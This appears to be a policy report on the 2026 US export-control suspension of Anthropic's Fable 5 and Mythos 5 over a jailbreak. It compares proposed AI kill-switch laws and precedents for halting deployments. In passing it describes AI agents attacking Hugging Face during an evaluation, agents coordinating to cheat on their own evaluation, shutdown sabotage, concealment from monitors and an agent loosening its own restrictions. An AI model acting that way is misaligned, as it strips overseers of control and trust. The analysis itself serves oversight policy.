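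Other countries' loss of confidence in American AI may last longer than the outage. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned of nations that others can unplug overnight. The Congressional Research Service concluded in July that the withdrawal had renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American AI, according to MeriTalk (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send one privately to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes regular use of such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and HSF Kramer's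 *License to Model* (2026) mentions that the chip designer Nvidia received them as recently as 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through, which explains much of the speed.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

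Neither fitted well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but says that using a country-specific rule to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide is unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

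The harder legal question is whether anything left the country. Fable's users send it text and get text back, while the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. BIS had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

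Commerce could answer that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a foreign lab can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review includes a counterargument based on precedent. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but regulators exempted object code, the version a machine runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

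Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests the government could instead argue that some of a model's answers themselves count as technology, for example if they contain information necessary to make cyberattack tools. He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, and thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The letter covered the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground".

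Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*), asking a judge to vacate the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later the government lifted the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. The case has produced no reported ruling, and a court might now treat it as moot, although Legion could reply that Commerce kept the right to impose the controls again. The June order therefore does not yet prove that Commerce has the power to impose such controls.

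### Was the danger real?

The administration's public case came mostly from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar. He says in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* that officials warned Anthropic of the jailbreak, that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so if Fable's safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release.

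Officials also trusted the company less than they had in the spring. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Critics also suspected officials of holding a grudge, since Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

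In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) makes the best argument for moving so quickly. If officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

Anthropic disputed the technical basis for the suspension. On the night of the shutdown, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later ran the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying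 this standard to every developer would halt all new releases.

More than 80 security executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask.

Anthropic had a large financial stake in this conclusion, but others could repeat its tests, whereas the government has not published its own. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the government had run some. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and said that Commerce does such assessments at CAISI, but neither he nor the unnamed official gave any results.

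Anthropic's tests showed that what Amazon had extracted was harmless, but they could not rule out that someone with more time would extract something worse by the same route. Officials could hardly have ruled that out in an afternoon either, so a short halt while they checked was defensible on the evidence they had. The halt became harder to defend with each day that they kept Fable offline without publishing evidence that it was unusually dangerous.

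### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by the Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards than Fable, because the government knew who would be using it.

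Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

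The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this known technique, not to jailbreaks in general. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the restored models were slightly worse for customers.

At the government's request, OpenAI released its next model on 26 June only to a small group of approved partners. An administration official had already told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and in July Kessler reminded companies that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not come forward. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime", although the executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed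 any licensing requirement.

### A day to stop, 18 days to restart

The response-time sum fits this case quite well, with the launch of Fable as the starting point.

| Stage | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the launch until Amazon's warning reached the government | About two days |
| Verification and decision | From the warning to Lutnick's letter | About a day |
| Execution | From the letter to both models going offline | Under five hours |
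| Repair and release, after the sum ends | From the shutdown to the lifting of the controls | 18 days |

Very few regulators could match the first three rows. Commerce already had an instrument it could use without a new rule or other departments' agreement, and a minister willing to use it. Execution was quick because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and complied despite objecting. Verification is the doubtful part, because the government has shown none of its evidence and may have saved time by checking very little.

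The sum excludes the time after the models went offline, when most of the disruption occurred. Halving the repair time would have restored customers' and security teams' tools nine days sooner, compared with about half a day saved by halving the time from warning to shutdown.

Part of the problem was that nobody had published a trigger for suspending a model. Anthropic and the officials had to argue by phone, against a deadline, over whether a narrow jailbreak was routine, as Anthropic thought, or grave, as the officials did. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had used, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide on restoring access (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A published trigger would have settled much of this beforehand.

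Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's evidence. A government would want its own scale, or at least its own scorers, because these companies would be grading their own products.

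The remedy was also much too broad. Export controls restrict access by nationality, but the concern was what the model would do for anyone who asked, including American criminals. An order limited to hacking-related requests would have let people keep using Fable for everything else. A partial halt is technically possible, since an older model now answers the requests that the new classifier blocks. It might not have been possible on 12 June, because the classifier took up to two weeks to arrive. But the government could have exempted vetted defenders in the original letter rather than two weeks later.

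Finally, the two sides had no agreed test for release. Anthropic's engineers arrived wanting to show they had already solved the problem. According to the official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and asked for more, and agency heads then gave their approval one by one. Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the testers thought highly of the safeguards but still wanted this particular flaw fixed. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the 18 days were taken up by necessary repairs or by bargaining.

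One case is not enough to judge how well such a halt works. No known attack was under way, so it is impossible to tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm, and a company that expected to win in court might have kept its model running. Commerce also had the advantage of dealing with an American company. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and Moonshot had no reason to shut down a model in response to a letter from Lutnick.

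## Writing a legal power to halt a deployment

Lutnick stretched an export law to cover Fable because Congress had written no law suited to the case. Since then, members of Congress and one developer have drafted powers specifically for halting a deployment. The drafts differ on which systems to cover, what evidence permits an order, who signs it, what officials can do short of a shutdown, and what a developer must build beforehand.

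### What is law and what is a proposal

Of the texts compared here, only the EU AI Act is in force. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Commission can demand access to the model for that purpose, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

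American states have relied on disclosure instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Congress has only proposals so far. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte proposed the *FRONTIER Act* in the House the same day, with Democratic support. Three members published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November, and the draft text followed on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that draft with a revised FRONTIER Act and with a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before each release. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current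 Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft in response to safety advocates' objections.

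| Text | Status, December 2026 | What permits a halt | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Law | A breach of the rules or a systemic risk, where a measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | One of four kinds of incident has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
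| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A "serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Private proposal, under revision | An imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge, at Commerce's request |

### Which systems to cover

Drafters want to cover only the few models that could do great harm. They can't measure dangerousness directly in a statute, so they go by the computing power used in training, the developer's size, or both.

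The Kill Switch Act covers an AI system if its training would have cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and if the company offers it to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. European law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

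Computing thresholds go out of date because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in three years by one that needs about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the July FRONTIER text would not cover the newer model. The threshold needs to fall as efficiency improves, but that text only lets officials raise it. A threshold in dollars has a similar problem, since $100 million buys more computation each year, but the Kill Switch Act at least requires Homeland Security to revise its definitions annually. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update its definitions.

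Under the Kill Switch Act's revenue test, a company qualifies if it earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, the developer of a model launched in June would fall outside the Act in the first months after launch, when people know least about the model, because it earned nothing from that model the year before. The drafters probably meant the developer's frontier systems as a group, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise during an emergency.

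Unreleased models are a bigger gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a model OpenAI had not yet released. A definition that covers only systems offered to outsiders may miss that model. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use as well as deployment. This is its biggest advantage over the Kill Switch Act and over the European power, which mainly concerns the market.

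The safest wording would cover every model that a large developer runs, released or not, and let the regulator add a smaller developer's model by name when tests show a dangerous ability. Lawmakers would then not have to guess today how much computation a dangerous model will need in 2029.

### What evidence is enough

Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security can issue an order only once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Act lists four kinds:

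- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

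The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and the suspension of Fable. The bill's emergency power probably would not have covered either event. In Fable's case, nobody had died and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The power covers misuse by a person only after the misuse has done enough damage.

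The attack on Hugging Face looks like a clear case of loss of control. However, an incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", and OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation. Homeland Security would reply that the agents left the test when they broke into another company. It should win that argument, but it would be better to settle the question before an attack. The department can change by rule which companies and systems the Act covers, but it cannot change the list of incidents that way.

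Parts of the list, however, are extremely broad. Concealment and loss of control have no minimum level of harm. An agent that loosens one of its own safety restrictions without permission in order to finish a job faster meets the definition of a loss of control. The order must be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the power to issue some kind of order would be available almost all the time.

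The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use risk as the trigger instead, so officials could act before anyone is hurt. A power that required harm first would be useless against a biological attack. The July FRONTIER text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The definition excludes help that is publicly available elsewhere. Anthropic would surely have raised that exclusion in June, when it showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

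This bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than a reader would expect. Under this definition, the risk must be imminent, but the disaster itself could be years away. For example, a model with a small but real chance of helping someone build a weapon poses that risk every day. If Congress wants to limit the power to emergencies, it needs to define imminence by when the harm would occur, such as by requiring that serious harm be likely before an ordinary proceeding could finish.

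Developers usually object that frightened officials will interpret loose triggers too broadly and shut down something harmless. The June order supports this objection, since nobody had defined what kind of jailbreak justified a halt. Precise triggers, however, can miss new dangers. It is hard to imagine a legislator in 2024 drafting a clause about 1,200 agents coordinating to cheat on their own evaluation, and a well-advised company can use a list of only known dangers to work out how to stay just outside it.

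The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law sets different triggers for different orders. A general clause about serious danger could support brief, partial measures, because a mistake would do little harm. A long or complete shutdown could require one of the listed conditions and written evidence. FRONTIER partly follows this approach. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days, whereas a final order needs a written finding. But the provisional order can be as broad as the final one, and 45 days offline could ruin a product.

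That bill also requires Commerce, if it has published methods for judging a danger, to apply them and attach the results before it makes a final finding. This provision is worth copying because it gives officials a reason to publish their tests before a crisis. Chatham House would go further and have some emergency powers activate automatically when a pre-defined condition occurs. Automatic activation suits conditions that anyone can verify in minutes, such as a developer's admission that it has lost control of a model, but not disputed test results.

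### Who decides

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to halt a deployment, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill sets no time limit for this consultation and doesn't say what happens if one of them can't be reached. It also puts the decision in a different department from the government's model testers, who work at CAISI, in the Department of Commerce.

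FRONTIER keeps the halt and release decisions in one department. The Commerce Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need their agreement. This is quicker, and it means one politician could overrule the government's technical experts on both decisions.

The European procedure has more steps. The AI Office consults a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model, and it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission asks for measures. The AI Act also applies procedural rights from the EU's general rules on product surveillance, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision takes effect. Officials can skip this step in urgent cases. Nobody yet knows how long an urgent European case would take.

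Anthropic's draft bill would have Commerce ask a judge to block a release, as Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Commerce stopped Fable with a letter, which supports his argument. But American federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases, sometimes without hearing the other side. The harder part is assembling evidence good enough for a judge, some of it secret, in the same few hours.

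Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, partly because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. But the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would be able to decide faster during that time without having a better way to find out what is happening.

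### What to do short of a shutdown

An official who can only leave a model running or turn it off for everyone will tend to wait too long, because turning it off is so drastic. The Kill Switch Act therefore calls for Homeland Security to consider a graduated framework. Its steps include slowing the system down, limiting who can use it or how much computing power it gets, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

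Each step suits a different emergency. Suspending accounts works against a few known criminals, but only until they open new ones. Disabling a capability, such as browsing the web or running code, works when the danger comes through one function and the developer can isolate it. Slowing a system gives defenders more time. At half speed, an attack that would have taken four hours takes eight, which matters if defenders need six. Slowing is a poor response to agents that have slipped out of control, because they keep working. Restoring an earlier version lets customers keep using the system safely if the fault is new, but not if the old model shares it.

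FRONTIER is more flexible. An order may apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and may depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. If it had been law in June, Commerce could have limited its order to hacking requests and promised to allow full service once a given safeguard passed a given test. Each order would also have to state the criteria for lifting it, so Anthropic would have known what to build.

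Chatham House distinguishes kill switches from "circuit breakers", which trip automatically when a model starts to produce something dangerous. Because no official has to give an order, a circuit breaker cuts the decision time to almost nothing. But it can respond only to dangers its designers foresaw, so a human-operated power has to cover the rest.

### Making sure the switch works

A halt order is useful only if the developer can carry it out, and no federal law currently requires developers to have that ability. The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to maintain the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then have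 to verify compliance, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary.

The duty to preserve the model is easy to overlook. An engineer who deletes a misbehaving model in a panic also deletes the best evidence of what went wrong, which the government may need to decide whether a related model is safe.

The bill does not require any company to test its shutdown switch. It relies on voluntary standards and on an audit after an order, by which time a failed shutdown would be a disaster. A frontier model may run in dozens of data centres, some owned by other companies, and it may have passwords to its customers' systems. Software that an agent has installed elsewhere will keep running after the model stops. A useful test would measure how long the developer takes to stop every running copy, including those on partners' servers, and to cancel the agents' credentials. The developer would run the test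 on a live service at a quiet hour, with a time limit and an inspector watching.

The Act also has a loophole for violations that result from a "technical defect", which do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. This is reasonable when a firm files a form incorrectly, but applied literally, it would also excuse a shutdown mechanism that fails during an emergency, which is the failure the Act exists to prevent.

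Companies that lack the required capability would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and companies that defy an order up to $20 million a day. A firm with $500 million of annual revenue, just large enough to fall under the Act, takes in $20 million in about two weeks. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order would be less than 15% of its daily revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is lower, at $10 million per violation per day, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that wilful violations would be crimes, and the prospect of prison would probably deter executives more than either fine.

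### How nuclear and aviation regulators use such powers

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have been able to issue orders that take effect immediately. The NRC can change, suspend or revoke a licence at once if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The licensee can ask for a hearing afterwards, and can challenge the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. Adequate evidence is a lower standard than proof, and it is a good model for AI because regulators will seldom have proof in time.

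An FAA order can take effect immediately when the agency determines that there is an emergency. The person affected then has 48 hours to challenge that determination before the National Transportation Safety Board, which must rule within five days. The Kill Switch Act sets the same two deadlines, but the company would petition the department that issued the order.

Both agencies use these powers often in small matters, such as cases involving a single pilot's licence or a worker who has falsified records. But the NRC has ordered working reactors to close only a few times, including five plants in March 1979 after the discovery of an error in the software used to check whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. The FAA has grounded an entire type of airliner only a handful of times since it grounded the DC-10 that year.

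| Case | From warning to order | From order to return |
|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom reactors, 1987 | About a week after a report of operators asleep on duty | About two years |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Within a day of the second battery failure, nine days after the first | Just over three months |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Three days after the second crash, 135 days after the first | 20 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX 9, 2024 | One day after a panel blew out in flight | About three weeks |
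| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About a day | 18 days |

Regulators act within days once a failure is visible to everyone, but much more slowly when the evidence is a calculation. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency sent pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash killed 157 people while Boeing was still working on the software.

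The NRC had a near disaster of the same kind. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and they drafted an order to close the reactor by the end of the year. The NRC had the authority to issue the order and good grounds for concern, but the owner objected and the staff let the reactor run until mid-February. In March workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel, down to a thin liner. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner money.

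Halting an AI deployment would be harder than these precedents suggest in one respect. Reactors and airliners need a licence to operate, so their regulators already have the designs, inspectors who know them and a permission they can withdraw. Except under the MONITOR Act's approach, an AI regulator would be stopping something that had needed no permission, and would know much less about it.

### When a halt is worth it

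A simple rule helps with the hesitation. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a needless halt, and L the loss that a justified halt prevents. If officials halt, they waste F whenever the danger turns out to be unreal, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If they do nothing, the expected cost is p × L. Halting is the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + L).

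If a needless halt would cost £200 million and a justified one would prevent a loss of £5 billion, officials should halt the model when the probability that the halt is justified exceeds 200 / 5,200, or about 4%. They should therefore act even if they think it 90% likely that nothing is wrong. A legal standard of "more likely than not" would be far too high for an emergency order.

The same arithmetic shows the value of partial measures. Suppose disabling one function would cost £20 million if needless and would prevent half the loss, £2.5 billion. That is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 20 / 2,520, or 0.8%. A full shutdown would add £180 million to the cost of a mistake and prevent the other £2.5 billion, so the extra step is worthwhile only above 180 / 2,680, or 6.7%. Officials should therefore disable the function between 0.8% and 6.7%, and shut the model down only above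 that. If a full shutdown were their only option, they would have to use it at 4%.

The rule assumes that L is a net figure, because even a justified halt disrupts customers, and that it counts only the harm the halt would prevent. L is smaller if an attacker could do the same thing with another model, which is why Anthropic's tests of rival models mattered so much. If three-quarters of the £5.2 billion of damage in the example would happen anyway, the halt prevents £1.3 billion of damage at a disruption cost of £200 million, and the threshold rises from 4% to about 15%.

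The rule also ignores the option of waiting for a test result, which officials often have. At p = 10%, an immediate halt has an expected cost of 0.9 × £200 million, or £180 million. Suppose a reliable test would take 12 hours, and that 5% of the £5 billion loss would occur during that time if the danger were real. Waiting then has an expected cost of £25 million. If half the loss would occur in those 12 hours, waiting has an expected cost of £250 million and officials should halt at once. The two options have equal expected costs when 36% of the loss would occur during the test. Officials therefore have to estimate how fast the damage would grow, as well as how large it might become.

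The rule fails when the potential loss is very large. If L is £1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and no expert can tell a probability of 0.02% from one ten times higher or lower. Anyone who could describe a terrible enough outcome could then justify any halt. For losses this large, officials would do better to rely on observable conditions, such as a model having copied its own weights, than on an estimate of p.

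An agency that always acts at probabilities just above 4% will be wrong about 24 times in 25. After the first dozen false alarms, developers will stop volunteering evidence and ministers will stop responding to its warnings. F should include some of that damage, which raises the threshold. Officials who face many weak warnings should probably lean towards brief, partial measures, even when the probability is high enough to justify a shutdown.

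### What no order can do

An order cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The FRONTIER Act goes further than most texts, because its orders would also apply to modified versions of the halted model and to later models trained largely on that model's outputs. But the orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act in concert with them, so they would not cover an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights. The Kill Switch Act could apply to a large cloud company that sells access to the model, but it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. Officials could still slow the spread by asking hosting sites to take down the files, but they would have to plan for the model remaining available, for instance by fixing the software flaws it can exploit.

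A regulator can enforce a halt order against a foreign developer only if the developer has something to lose in the country. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes. In January 2025, the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still reach the website, and anyone could still download the model. Foreign developers' responses to a British halt order would probably vary in the same way, depending on how much they valued their British customers.

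Even an order that the developer obeys may do harm if hospitals or networks depend on the model. That harm increases F in the rule. If stopping a hospital's admissions system would do as much damage as the danger itself, F equals L and the threshold rises from 4% to 50%. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the part of the bill about emergency orders does not include that duty.

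A legal power to halt a deployment would work better if orders could take effect in stages. If a public chatbot and hospitals use the same model, the chatbot could stop within the hour, while hospitals got a day to move to an older model or to paper, with an engineer watching the system in the meantime. This works only if hospitals have kept the older model ready and have practised working without the new one, because an order can't require either of those things on the day.

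## Agreeing access to models and incident reports in advance

An official deciding whether to halt a model needs to know what it has done, and usually only the developer can show them. Officials can get this information faster if the developer has agreed beforehand whom they can call, what they may see, and when the company must report a problem without being asked. Governments made similar agreements with vaccine manufacturers before and during the last two pandemics, with mixed results.

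### What vaccine contracts did for speed

In 2007 Britain signed contracts with the drug companies GSK and Baxter for pandemic flu vaccine, to take effect when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It did so on 11 June 2009. Britain already had its place in the queue and began vaccinating 132 days later, on 21 October. The contracts had removed the need to negotiate during the pandemic but could not shorten the months it takes to make a vaccine. Poorer countries without contracts depended on donations, which began to arrive in early 2010.

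The trigger worked as written, but this was a problem because the WHO's definition of a pandemic depended on how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Most people who caught this one recovered easily. Britain used a break clause to end its order with Baxter, but the GSK contract had no such clause, so the government had to negotiate a smaller delivery.

Governments could also delay deliveries under a contract. In 2009, the Australian manufacturer CSL met Australia's needs before filling an American order because the Australian government wanted it to.

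The WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2011, is a trade agreed in advance. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the Framework, countries share samples quickly, and a manufacturer that receives them signs a contract promising something in return, such as at least 10% of its vaccine production in a pandemic. The Framework covers only flu, so it did not apply to COVID-19, and it has not been tested because there has been no flu pandemic since it was adopted.

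The contracts with AstraZeneca did face a test. Britain announced its deal for the company's COVID-19 vaccine in May 2020 and spent the following months helping to set up factories. The European Union signed its formal contract on 27 August, and Britain signed its own the next day. Both contracts required the company only to make "best reasonable efforts" to deliver on time, and both buyers were disappointed at first. Britain had hoped for 30 million doses by September 2020 but had about half a million ready when it began using the vaccine on 4 January 2021.

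On 22 January AstraZeneca told the European Commission that vaccine deliveries would fall far short. By the end of March it had supplied about 30 million of the 120 million doses the Commission expected. The Commission said its contract listed British factories among those that could supply the EU. AstraZeneca replied that it had promised effort rather than specific quantities, and that British orders came first at those factories. Britain's contract let the government end it and seek redress if anyone pressed the company to hold up British supplies.

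The Commission sued in April. On 18 June a Brussels judge found that AstraZeneca should have used the British factories too. The judge ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses by three fixed dates, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, or €500 million if none arrived. The ruling came 147 days after the company announced the shortfall, and by then the EU was getting most of its vaccine from Pfizer.

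The terms that an outsider could check held up under pressure: the trigger, the break clause, the list of factories and, once the judge had added them, the delivery dates. The two sides argued for five months over "best reasonable efforts". An AI developer's promise of "timely cooperation" would probably fail in the same way, and no court could fix it within hours. But Britain's advantage seems to have come at least as much from the months its officials spent working with the company as from its contract.

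### The access governments have now

AISI relies on the labs' goodwill for access to models, because the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not legally binding. AISI can therefore lose access to new models, as it did for 17 days in September. The American request to the labs resembled Australia's pressure on CSL, but AISI had no equivalent of the British clause against interference with supply.

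CAISI's arrangements are also voluntary. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing anything about the tests.

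President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a wider scheme, under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), the 30-day limit was a compromise between the 90-day limit in the original draft and the 14 days companies wanted.

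The director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are covered, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the conditions on access, which include confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders and respect for intellectual property.

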